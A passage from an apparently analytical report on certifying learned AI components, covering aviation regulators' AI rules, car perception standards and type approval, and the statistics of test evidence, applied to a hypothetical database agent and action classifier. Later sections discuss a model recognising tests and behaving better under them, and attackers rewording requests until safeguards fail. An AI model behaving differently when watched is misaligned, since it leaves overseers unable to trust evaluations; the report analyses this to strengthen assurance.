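EASA began with general guidance. It published AI roadmaps in 2020 and 2023, with concept papers between and after them. Meanwhile, it handles early applications through conditions written for each project. The FAA started later, in about 2022, and develops standards from the applications it receives. In its 2024 roadmap, it asks applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, to start with low-criticality functions, and to gain experience where less is at stake, such as in drones and cargo flights. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once deployed, from "learning" AI, which does, and its initial approvals will cover only learned AI.

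A company that applies to EASA can read most of the agency's objectives before it designs anything, but some of them have never been applied to a real product. The FAA develops its requirements from real products, but the next applicant may learn little from a case as undemanding as the cruise-level adviser. Both regulators are starting with models that do not learn in service, and neither has accepted a general method for levels A and B.

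They disagree more about what should count as evidence. The FAA objects that ED-324 puts too much weight on development and too little on the finished model, and it lists what it wants measured instead. An applicant would state requirements for the deployed model's precision, expected error, statistical confidence in its outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It would also describe how the model behaves inside and outside its domain, and show that the data cover the valid inputs. Then it would give evidence for each.

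In the drafting committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and treat safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds. But they also state that a deployed model is simply software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That classification doesn't suit a network that finds the runway in, say, 99.7% of images. The engineers who assess the whole aircraft need the error rate, which a verdict of "correct" would not give them.

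The FAA is right that no record of careful training can replace results from the deployed model. But assessors still need those records to know whether they can trust the results. If test images leaked into the training set, the deployed model will score well, and an assessor won't be able to detect the leak from the score. An assessor who can't check everything could sample the process records, but should insist on complete results for the deployed model.

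### Where the rules stand in late 2026

None of aviation's new rules for learned components is final. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn its guidance into detailed specifications. EASA describes the proposal as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The rules build on the 2024 concept paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work. The cap appears to have survived in some form. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars continuous learning in safety-related systems.

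The proposal is general and needs a second proposal to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic and other fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the second proposal in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not issued it by September, nor had it published its responses to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period closed in March.

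In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed revision of the concept paper, Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. It also covers "Level 3" systems, which may operate with no person present. The numbered levels measure how much authority a system has, and EASA treats them as largely separate from levels A to D, so guidance on more autonomous systems does not in itself raise the cap. In early December, EASA's web page for the draft, *More information on the concept paper consultation*, still offered only the proposed version.

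ED-324 is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and in August 2025 was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence* working group page of EUROCAE, the European standards body, listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027. Until the standard and the rules are in place, EASA can apply its cap only project by project.

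### What a cap would mean for frontier models

A regulator of frontier models could adopt a similar cap without using aviation's lettered assurance levels. It would specify the worst harm that a developer may rely on a learned safeguard to prevent when nobody has verified the safeguard's reliability. For any worse harm, the developer would need a further barrier supported by its own evidence.

For the agent that must ask before it deletes, a deletion might count as minor if the customer can restore everything from a backup within an hour, major if a firm permanently loses a month of orders, and hazardous if a hospital loses access to its patients' records during treatment. With a cap at "major", the developer could rely on its action classifier alone for the order system. The hospital would need a further safeguard, such as backups that the agent has no permission to touch, which would limit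 what the agent can access without changing its abilities.

Level C may be too generous a starting point, however. In aviation, it is available to components that have gone through learning assurance, which a general-purpose model could not do. Its inputs can be any text, so nobody can divide them into cells and count the examples. Its training data may include much of the public internet, which makes an independent test set hard to guarantee. EASA also requires a company that buys a trained model to identify the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them, but a company that builds a database agent on a frontier model has no dependable way to switch off the model's unrelated knowledge. The action classifier comes closer to meeting these requirements because it has one task and people can label its inputs. A developer who wanted a higher limit would do better to seek it for the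 classifier than for the agent's own training.

Frontier developers would be the first to object, because so many of their safeguards are learned. The conflict would be sharpest over misuse. If a model could help someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands, and only refusal training and classifiers prevented this, a strict cap would rule out general release. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability, or restrict who can use it. Developers could fairly reply that no written rule can recognise every dangerous request, so the cap requires a safeguard that does not exist. In aviation, a company in that position has to delay its product.

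A second, stronger objection is that a cap on learned safeguards may push developers towards human approval, which can be worse. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped a dangerous command far more reliably than people did. A regulator that accepted an approval button as the extra barrier would have made the customer's data less safe. EASA likewise warns in its September 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The rule should therefore require evidence that the extra barrier works, whether it is a person, a program or a backup.

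Others would find any such cap too lax. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, and it made no exception for lower levels of harm. A cap could also be too lax if the regulator grades a failure by its effect on one system, as engineers do with aircraft. Thousands of customers may run agents built on the same model. If an update made the classifier miss a common deletion command, each firm's loss might count as major, and all the losses could happen on the same afternoon. The regulator would have to grade the harm across every system that one failure could reach.

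## Setting a requirement for a learned component: car perception

A cap on harm does not specify how well a component has to work. If an assessor accepts that a car may rely partly on a network that detects stop signs, someone still has to decide how many signs the network may miss. To set that limit, engineers in the car industry start from a harm that the whole vehicle must avoid, work back to an error rate for the learned component, and then argue that the component achieves it.

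### What the car standards cover

A self-driving car can run a stop sign for several reasons, which different standards cover. ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, covers faults, such as a memory chip corrupting the camera image or a programming mistake discarding the network's output. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the conditions, such as a camera that cannot make out the sign in fog. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly from whether that function is safe enough. A network that misses a faded sign may contain no fault, in which case correcting a line of code cannot fix it.

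ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI elements but contains no table of acceptable error rates. It says that AI has too many uses in cars, and is changing too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Developers must instead build a safety argument specific to their project. The specification also leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle, so the harm target has to come from those standards.

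This is candid, but it gives the assessor more work. Two companies could both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and arrive at very different error rates, and the assessor would have to judge each company's reasoning. The document may change soon, because ISO lists it as due for revision.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics the case must address, including hazards a developer might forget, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. An assessor could use ISO/PAS 8800 to judge the argument about the sign detector and UL 4600 to look for gaps in the wider case.

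### From missed stop signs to a number for the network

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example of sign recognition in a car for BSI, the British standards body. Ordinary code adjusts each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or too noisy. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. Other software tracks the signs from image to image and decides whether to brake.

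The engineers derive the network's requirements in four steps:

1. They decide how many missed stop signs the vehicle can tolerate per 1,000 miles.
2. They estimate how many stop signs it will pass in that distance. If they tolerate M misses and expect N signs, the chance of missing any one sign must be no higher than M/N.
3. They work out how many frames (single camera images) will show each sign, and in how many of them the network must detect it before the car can safely respond.
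4. They calculate how far away detection has to happen, from the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions.

For stop signs on the car's planned path, this gives three requirements. The network must detect the sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must avoid reporting a sign where there is none, with a figure of 99% per frame. This wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that false detections may occur in at most 1% of frames. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

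The second and third requirements are there because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and a car that misplaces a sign may obey one meant for an exit lane. The distance looks generous, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within 80 metres by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, less than a third of the hard braking assumed for the car that had to avoid an obstacle.

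The false-detection limit of 1% of frames is looser than it looks, because at ten frames per second it allows a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. The car is therefore safe only if the software that uses the detections waits for several before it acts, and the safety case should state that assumption.

Hawkins gives no values for M and N, so a reader cannot check that 95% follows from them. This matters little in a teaching example, but in a real application the assessor should ask for both values first, because whoever set M decided how much harm is acceptable.

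### What the training data must contain

Developers usually score object detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit the signs. Hawkins turns the three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 and notes that the developer must justify that threshold. With a combined score, a network can make up for missed signs by raising few false alarms, although the two errors cause different accidents. An assessor should therefore also ask for the three results separately.

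The network has to reach 0.90 across a range of conditions, with four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for lighting, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every one that can occur in practice. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 per type if spread evenly, which is too few for even one image per combination. Some combinations may never occur, but the developer would have to say which ones and why.

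The other data requirements show how much judgement goes into such a file. The images come from German roads and the car is meant for British ones, so the developer removes signs that Britain doesn't use. The data still lacks British signs that Germany doesn't have, though this matters less for stop signs than for others. The camera differs from the one on the car but has the same resolution and comparable performance. People trained to label partly hidden signs draw the boxes by hand, and someone checks a random sample. To balance the sign types, the developer merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs.

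The developer has too few images of heavy rain, so it makes more, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. The image generator is also a learned component, so it belongs on the dependency list even though it never goes into the car. If its rain hides less of a sign than real rain does, the network will look more robust than it is. Hawkins has someone check a random sample of the generated images for accuracy. Comparing them with even a few hundred photographs of real heavy rain would provide better evidence.

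### Verification and the argument

The developer starts from a network built for a self-driving truck and trains many versions of it. The developer keeps the versions that meet the requirements on a separate test set and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. People who were not involved in the development then assemble a new set of images to verify the chosen network. They include extreme conditions and combinations of conditions that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

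The main worry about this car's camera is fog. In one test, the developer adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the score drops below 0.90. The chosen network stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The aim is to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but 0.5 is only a setting in image-processing software. To complete the argument, the developer would have to convert that setting into metres of visibility and find out how well drivers spot stop signs in the same fog.

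Hawkins builds the safety argument alongside this work, adding a part at each stage: the vehicle's needs, the network's requirements, the data, the choice of model and the verification, so an assessor can challenge one part at a time.

### When the same sign is missed in every frame

The step from signs to frames is the weakest. Suppose the camera captures 20 frames of each stop sign as the car approaches, and the network misses 5% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames would be 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Even if the car needed ten detections to brake, it would fail to brake at about one sign in two billion.

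But misses are rarely independent. Ivy that covers half of a sign covers it in every frame. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is unreadable throughout the car's approach, and that the network detects every other sign in every frame. The network would be right in 99.9% of frames, far above the required 95%, but the car would still drive through one stop sign in every 1,000.

| How the misses fall | Frames with a correct detection | Signs missed in all 20 frames |
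|---|---|---|
| Every frame has its own 5% chance of a miss | 95% | About 1 in 10²⁶ |
| One sign in 1,000 is unreadable throughout, and the network never misses the rest | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One sign in 20 is unreadable throughout, and the network never misses the rest | 95% | 1 in 20 |

All three networks meet the requirement, but the one with the best per-frame score is far more dangerous than the one at the top of the table. If cars pass a stop sign every five miles on average, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would run 200 stop signs a week with the 99.9% network.

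Distance causes a similar problem. A car that brakes smoothly from 20 metres per second over 80 metres spends half of that time in the last 20 metres. If the developer records test images during normal driving, about half will show the sign from within 20 metres, where it is easiest to read and the car should already have slowed down. A high score on such images would be weak evidence of detection at 70 metres, where it matters most.

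The remedy is to state the requirement per sign. The network must detect all but M/N of the stop signs the car encounters, each in enough frames before the car passes the last point from which it can stop comfortably. Testers would then count signs instead of frames. This gives a much smaller sample, since 20,000 frames may show only 1,000 signs, and proving a low failure rate requires many signs. The developer should also keep all frames of one sign in the same dataset. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the network may score well because it has already seen that sign.

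### Telling the vehicle's designers what the network cannot do

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for some of its inputs. Regulators in other fields could copy this requirement. Hawkins adds that developers should also report the conditions that trigger each weakness, so that the vehicle's designers can address it.

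In the example, the designers would learn that the network is reliable only up to a certain fog density. They could prevent the car from driving itself in thicker fog, or add a map of known stop signs as a second source. Either choice creates new work. A fog limit is useful only if the car can measure the fog's density, and if another network estimates that, the designers have added another learned component to the list.

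The duty to report weaknesses matters because the network's developers know that it fails on half-hidden signs but may not know how fast the car will be going when it meets one. The vehicle's designers know the speeds, but without a report they would see only a score of 0.90. The duty can cover only weaknesses that someone has found, and a developer who measures accuracy only on individual frames may never notice that the same few signs account for most of the misses.

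### How the law uses these arguments

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and it expressly counts missed detections as a safety matter even when nothing in the car has broken. But manufacturers define the acceptance criteria themselves, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful drivers where such data exist. The authority therefore has to assess the criteria as well as whether the car meets them.

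For now the EU also limits how many people a mistake could affect, by letting manufacturers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The parking rules are much more concrete than the general ones. The car must avoid colliding with anything in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, and the car has to stop for it. The remaining gap is that the manufacturer specifies what the smallest relevant object is, so an authority should refuse any definition that leaves out a crawling child.

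The United Nations has written rules for wider use, but in early December 2026 the binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet adopted, and no manufacturer could obtain an approval under it. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two versions of the same text on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported both as adopted. The United Nations (2026) then notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote, and a UN official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

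The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to adopt.

Under both versions, the manufacturer must show through a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the UN session reports, the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service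 than on strict tests. This approach suits a technology that nobody can specify fully, but it makes the outcome depend on how well the assessor can judge an argument. Under the 1958 agreement, a car that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks, so a weak assessor in one country could allow a car with a weak safety case to be sold in all of them. The rules are also likely to change, as the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments.

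Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false or misleading safety information, which gives the duty to report weaknesses some legal force. The government says it aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

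The United States has no federal approval step, although states can add their own. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission before a driverless taxi service can operate. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after an incident, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither, so Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA has still shown some interest. It invited comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026),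 and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an NHTSA document from October 2026 that includes the safety case among its potential chapters.

### What a fleet's record can show

Once cars are in service, a regulator can also look at their record on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars were in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself, so an assessor should ask for the data behind them. The company has also recalled its software to correct particular defects.

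A fleet can have a good average safety record and still have a serious defect, just as a network can pass a requirement set at 99.9% of frames and still miss the same sign every time. If a fleet's cars cannot recognise construction closures, they could mishandle every one and barely change the average, because closures make up a tiny share of the miles driven. A regulator therefore needs to test both the overall level of risk and particular defects. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk concerns the overall level, on which such a fleet could still do well. An American recall concerns a particular defect, which a good average elsewhere does not excuse.

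The British and UN benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, but crash statistics normally include drunk and exhausted drivers as well. A fleet that crashes less often than the drivers in those statistics may not crash less often than careful and competent ones. A fleet with a wide enough lead may well meet the stricter benchmark too, but the comparison alone does not show whether it does.

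### Deriving a requirement for an AI agent

A frontier developer could derive a requirement for its agent in the same way. Suppose it decides to allow at most one unapproved permanent loss of data a year across all its customers. Its logs show ten million tasks a year, of which one in 1,000 involves a destructive action, for a total of 10,000 destructive actions. If the agent fails to ask for approval in one case out of 100, then 100 unapproved actions reach the classifier, which must miss no more than one of them.

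Real classifiers appear to fall well short of this. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. A classifier that performed equally well here would let 11 losses through each year. The number could be higher, because the classifier may also struggle with the actions that the agent fails to recognise as destructive.

Frontier developers seldom publish the numbers this calculation needs. A developer would have to state how much harm it tolerates and measure how often destructive actions come up in real use as well as in tests. It would also need a list of conditions like the one for rain and fog, perhaps covering the type of database, the customer's permissions, the length of the session and how vaguely the user phrased the request.

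As with stop signs, the choice of what to count matters. One customer may delete records with its own script, called "tidy", which the classifier allows every time. The classifier might still catch 99.9% of destructive actions across all customers while leaving that customer's records unprotected. The developer should therefore report results by customer and by type of command as well as by action. It should also tell customers which commands the classifier handles badly, so that they can withhold a permission or keep a backup.

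The method stops working when someone is trying to cause the harm. Ivy covers a stop sign by chance, but an attacker who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until a version gets through, and can then share it. The rate at which a safeguard fails on typical requests is weak evidence of how long that would take. For deliberate misuse, a developer would need to base its requirement on how much effort a capable attacker needs to get past the safeguard. If the developer cannot estimate that effort, the regulator can only cap how much harm the safeguard is trusted to prevent.

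## Judging how much a test result proves

The developer tests a component against a requirement, such as missing at most one destructive action in 100, and reports the result. That result describes only the cases in the test. The assessor has to judge what it shows about the failure rate in use, which depends on how many cases there were and how the developer chose and scored them.

### What a clean run supports

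Suppose a component fails each trial with probability p, and that no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence against a failure rate of p if a component that bad would seldom produce one. By convention, "seldom" means at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n ≈ 3/p. A developer who wants to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 1,000.

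| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The invented agent sought approval in all of its 1,000 test tasks, which supports a failure rate below 0.3%, better than the 1% the developer assumed when it set the classifier's limit. But a trial counts only if the component had a chance to fail. In the developer's logs, one task in 1,000 involves a destructive action, so 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use would contain about one, and a perfect score on them would be almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

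Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another way to interpret a test with no failures. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it work without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it works for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only a 50% chance of working for another t₀. By the same formula, an agent that has passed all 1,000 of its trials has about a 9% chance of taking the coming year's 10,000 destructive actions without failing to ask.

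### When the test finds failures

The developer also tests its action classifier on 300 destructive actions, and the classifier misses 15, or 5%. Another 300 actions would probably give a slightly different miss rate. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or about 1.3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 5% gives a range of 2.5% to 7.5%. A more accurate method, which allows for the lopsided spread of results when the rate is near zero, gives roughly 3% to 8%.

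The classifier was allowed to miss 1 in 100. Even the bottom of the interval is three times that limit, which is enough to conclude that the classifier fails. To meet the limit at 95% confidence with only 300 actions, it would have had to miss none of them.

### Rates too low to test

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the short formula, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait was more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The calculation assumed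 a constant failure rate, and a changing one would need even more testing.

Fixing faults as testing finds them does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experiment in which testers removed faults from six programs one at a time. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

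The target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Aviation can work with this target because it excludes software faults. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* explains that assessors judge ordinary software by how engineers developed it instead of calculating a failure probability. Wherever the safety assessment needs numbers for a learned component, however, EASA wants developers to estimate its failure probability conservatively from performance measurements, so they would have to measure a quantity that aviation has never measured for critical software.

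*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the calculation to driverless cars. It starts from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's true death rate matched the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars cause no more of them.

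Fleets are much larger now, but an operator collects most of its mileage after deploying its cars, too late to inform the decision on first approval. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that researchers had since explored many limits of such calculations. The arithmetic still holds, but it gives only a minimum mileage.

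AI agents are easier to test in one respect. Butler and Finelli found that testers can demonstrate even very low failure rates if a system acts rarely and each trial is quick. The hypothetical developer tolerates one unapproved loss a year among 10,000 destructive actions. To support that rate, it would need 30,000 trials of the agent and classifier together without a failure, which it could run in parallel on many computers. A disaster that must not happen once in 50 billion requests would require 150 billion trials, which is too many to run. For ordinary harms, though, a developer can run enough trials, and it is harder to determine whether they are the right ones.

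### What the numbers assume

All these figures assume that the trials come from the conditions of use, are independent and were scored correctly, and that customers receive the version tested. With frontier models, any of these assumptions can fail. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

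Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies only to a system in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it for another. An agent's environment also changes in response to the agent. A customer who tires of approval requests may tell the agent that everything in a folder is expendable, or put the deletions inside a script that the classifier allows. The classifier then receives more of the actions it handles badly, and the interval of 3% to 8% no longer applies. Small changes in wording can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests, at rates of 5% to 20%. The developer should therefore keep adding recent cases from real use to its tests.

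A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose the agent always asks for approval when it recognises a test, but otherwise fails to ask 2% of the time. If it recognises 90% of the 1,000 tasks as tests, only the other 100 could reveal the problem, and the chance that it asks for approval in all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If it recognises every test, adding more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

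A developer can check how realistic its simulated tests are by asking another model to distinguish them from records of real use. If that model does only slightly better than guessing, the result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the agent recognises a test, because the agent may be better at spotting flaws in a simulation. A scenario invented for a safety test may also be easier to recognise than one based on a real task. An assessor should ask how often the agent recognised the developer's own test tasks, and how it behaved in those where it showed no sign of doing so, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

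Trials are not independent when many of them are versions of the same one, like video frames in which ivy hides the same stop sign. If an AI model wrote the 1,000 tasks by rewording 50 scenarios, each scenario appears 20 times. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If the agent always behaves the same way in all versions of a scenario, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 tasks count as only 50 independent tasks. They then support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6%, not 0.3%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 95 tasks and support a rate below about 3%. Similarly, if the classifier's 300 actions came from 30 customers, ten from each, and ρ were 0.3, its interval would widen to roughly 2% to 12%.

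People can't read 30,000 transcripts, so the developer uses an AI grader to score them. If the grader misses failures at random, the test result is only somewhat weaker. In the ShellBench study, the AI judge passed three of the 13 safety failures that people found. If the agent's grader missed the same share, the 1,000 passes would support a failure rate below 0.4% instead of 0.3%. Systematic misses are much worse. If the grader always accepts "clean this up" as approval for a deletion, it will pass every failure of that kind, however many tasks the developer adds.

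Re-marking a sample by hand can leave many failures undetected. If people re-mark 50 of the 1,000 passes and find no mistakes, they have shown only that fewer than about 6% of the passes are wrong, so nearly 60 failures could remain. Planting known failures among the transcripts is a more efficient check. If the grader catches all of 59 planted failures, that is evidence that it catches more than 95% of failures of those kinds.

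Frontier developers also change their models often, and each change weakens the earlier evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and the only way to regain confidence seems to be running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A developer that updates its agent weekly might therefore need 30,000 new trials a week.

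A clean test result proves less if the developer ran the same tests on many versions. Suppose a developer gives 20 versions 3,000 trials each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the developer reports only that version, the result is very weak evidence, though it looks strong. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that developers who try several models on one test set may invalidate their guarantees unless they carefully control how they do it. An assessor should ask how many versions the developer tested and require a fresh test set for the chosen one.

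### Bounds on performance with unseen data

Mathematicians have looked for a way to predict a network's error rate on new data from its error rate in training. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that this gap is smaller than some value ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. EASA asks developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", check them against the test data, and add a matching margin to the performance they require of the component.

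The classical bound depends on the number of training examples, n, and on how flexible the family of models is. The measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that models in the family could label in every possible way. EASA gives the bound as

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

A network with a million weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points between the error rate in training and the error rate in use. A network with 1% errors in training could then have up to 56% errors in use without violating the bound. Reducing the gap to one point would take more than 120 billion images.

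The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible source of data. A large network is flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels, so the bound has to allow for this. Trained networks usually do far better on new data than the bound guarantees, but the formula doesn't include what the particular network learned. EASA concedes that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

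EASA's fallback is a bound that is calculated from a large separate test set and does not depend on the network's size. With 10,000 fresh images, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. This bound is much more useful, but it comes from sampling, so it requires the same assumptions as any other test result. It also applies only to the average over all inputs, as EASA notes, so errors may still be common in some conditions. EASA therefore suggests that developers look for the parts of the operational design domain where errors cluster, and limit the component's use there or add other protection.

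EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners for the agency, tested generalisation bounds on aviation tasks. The tasks included transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Some bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test set would hold on new data, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on one could choose the worse network.

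They recommend adding other evidence, including simulation, statistical tests and analysis of the errors. They also ask what kinds of errors make up the other 5% when a network is 95% accurate. An assessor can give weight to a tight bound on a small network, such as one that takes a few numbers from an aircraft's instruments. For a frontier model with billions of weights, the classical formula gives no useful bound, so the assessor has to rely on tests.

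### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems by statistical testing. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (not the δ in the generalisation bound), and the range of inputs over which it must hold, ε. The developer must then show that its system's failure rate stays within δ. A third party could repeat the test with the same two values, without access to the model's internals, and confirm or overturn the certificate.

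They run the test with a method called RoMA and an extension, gRoMA, both of which Levy helped develop. RoMA takes an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many copies with small random changes, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), or do so after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one kind, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error. The curve lets the method estimate the rate of failures too rare to have appeared in the sample, so the estimate depends on how well the curve fits.

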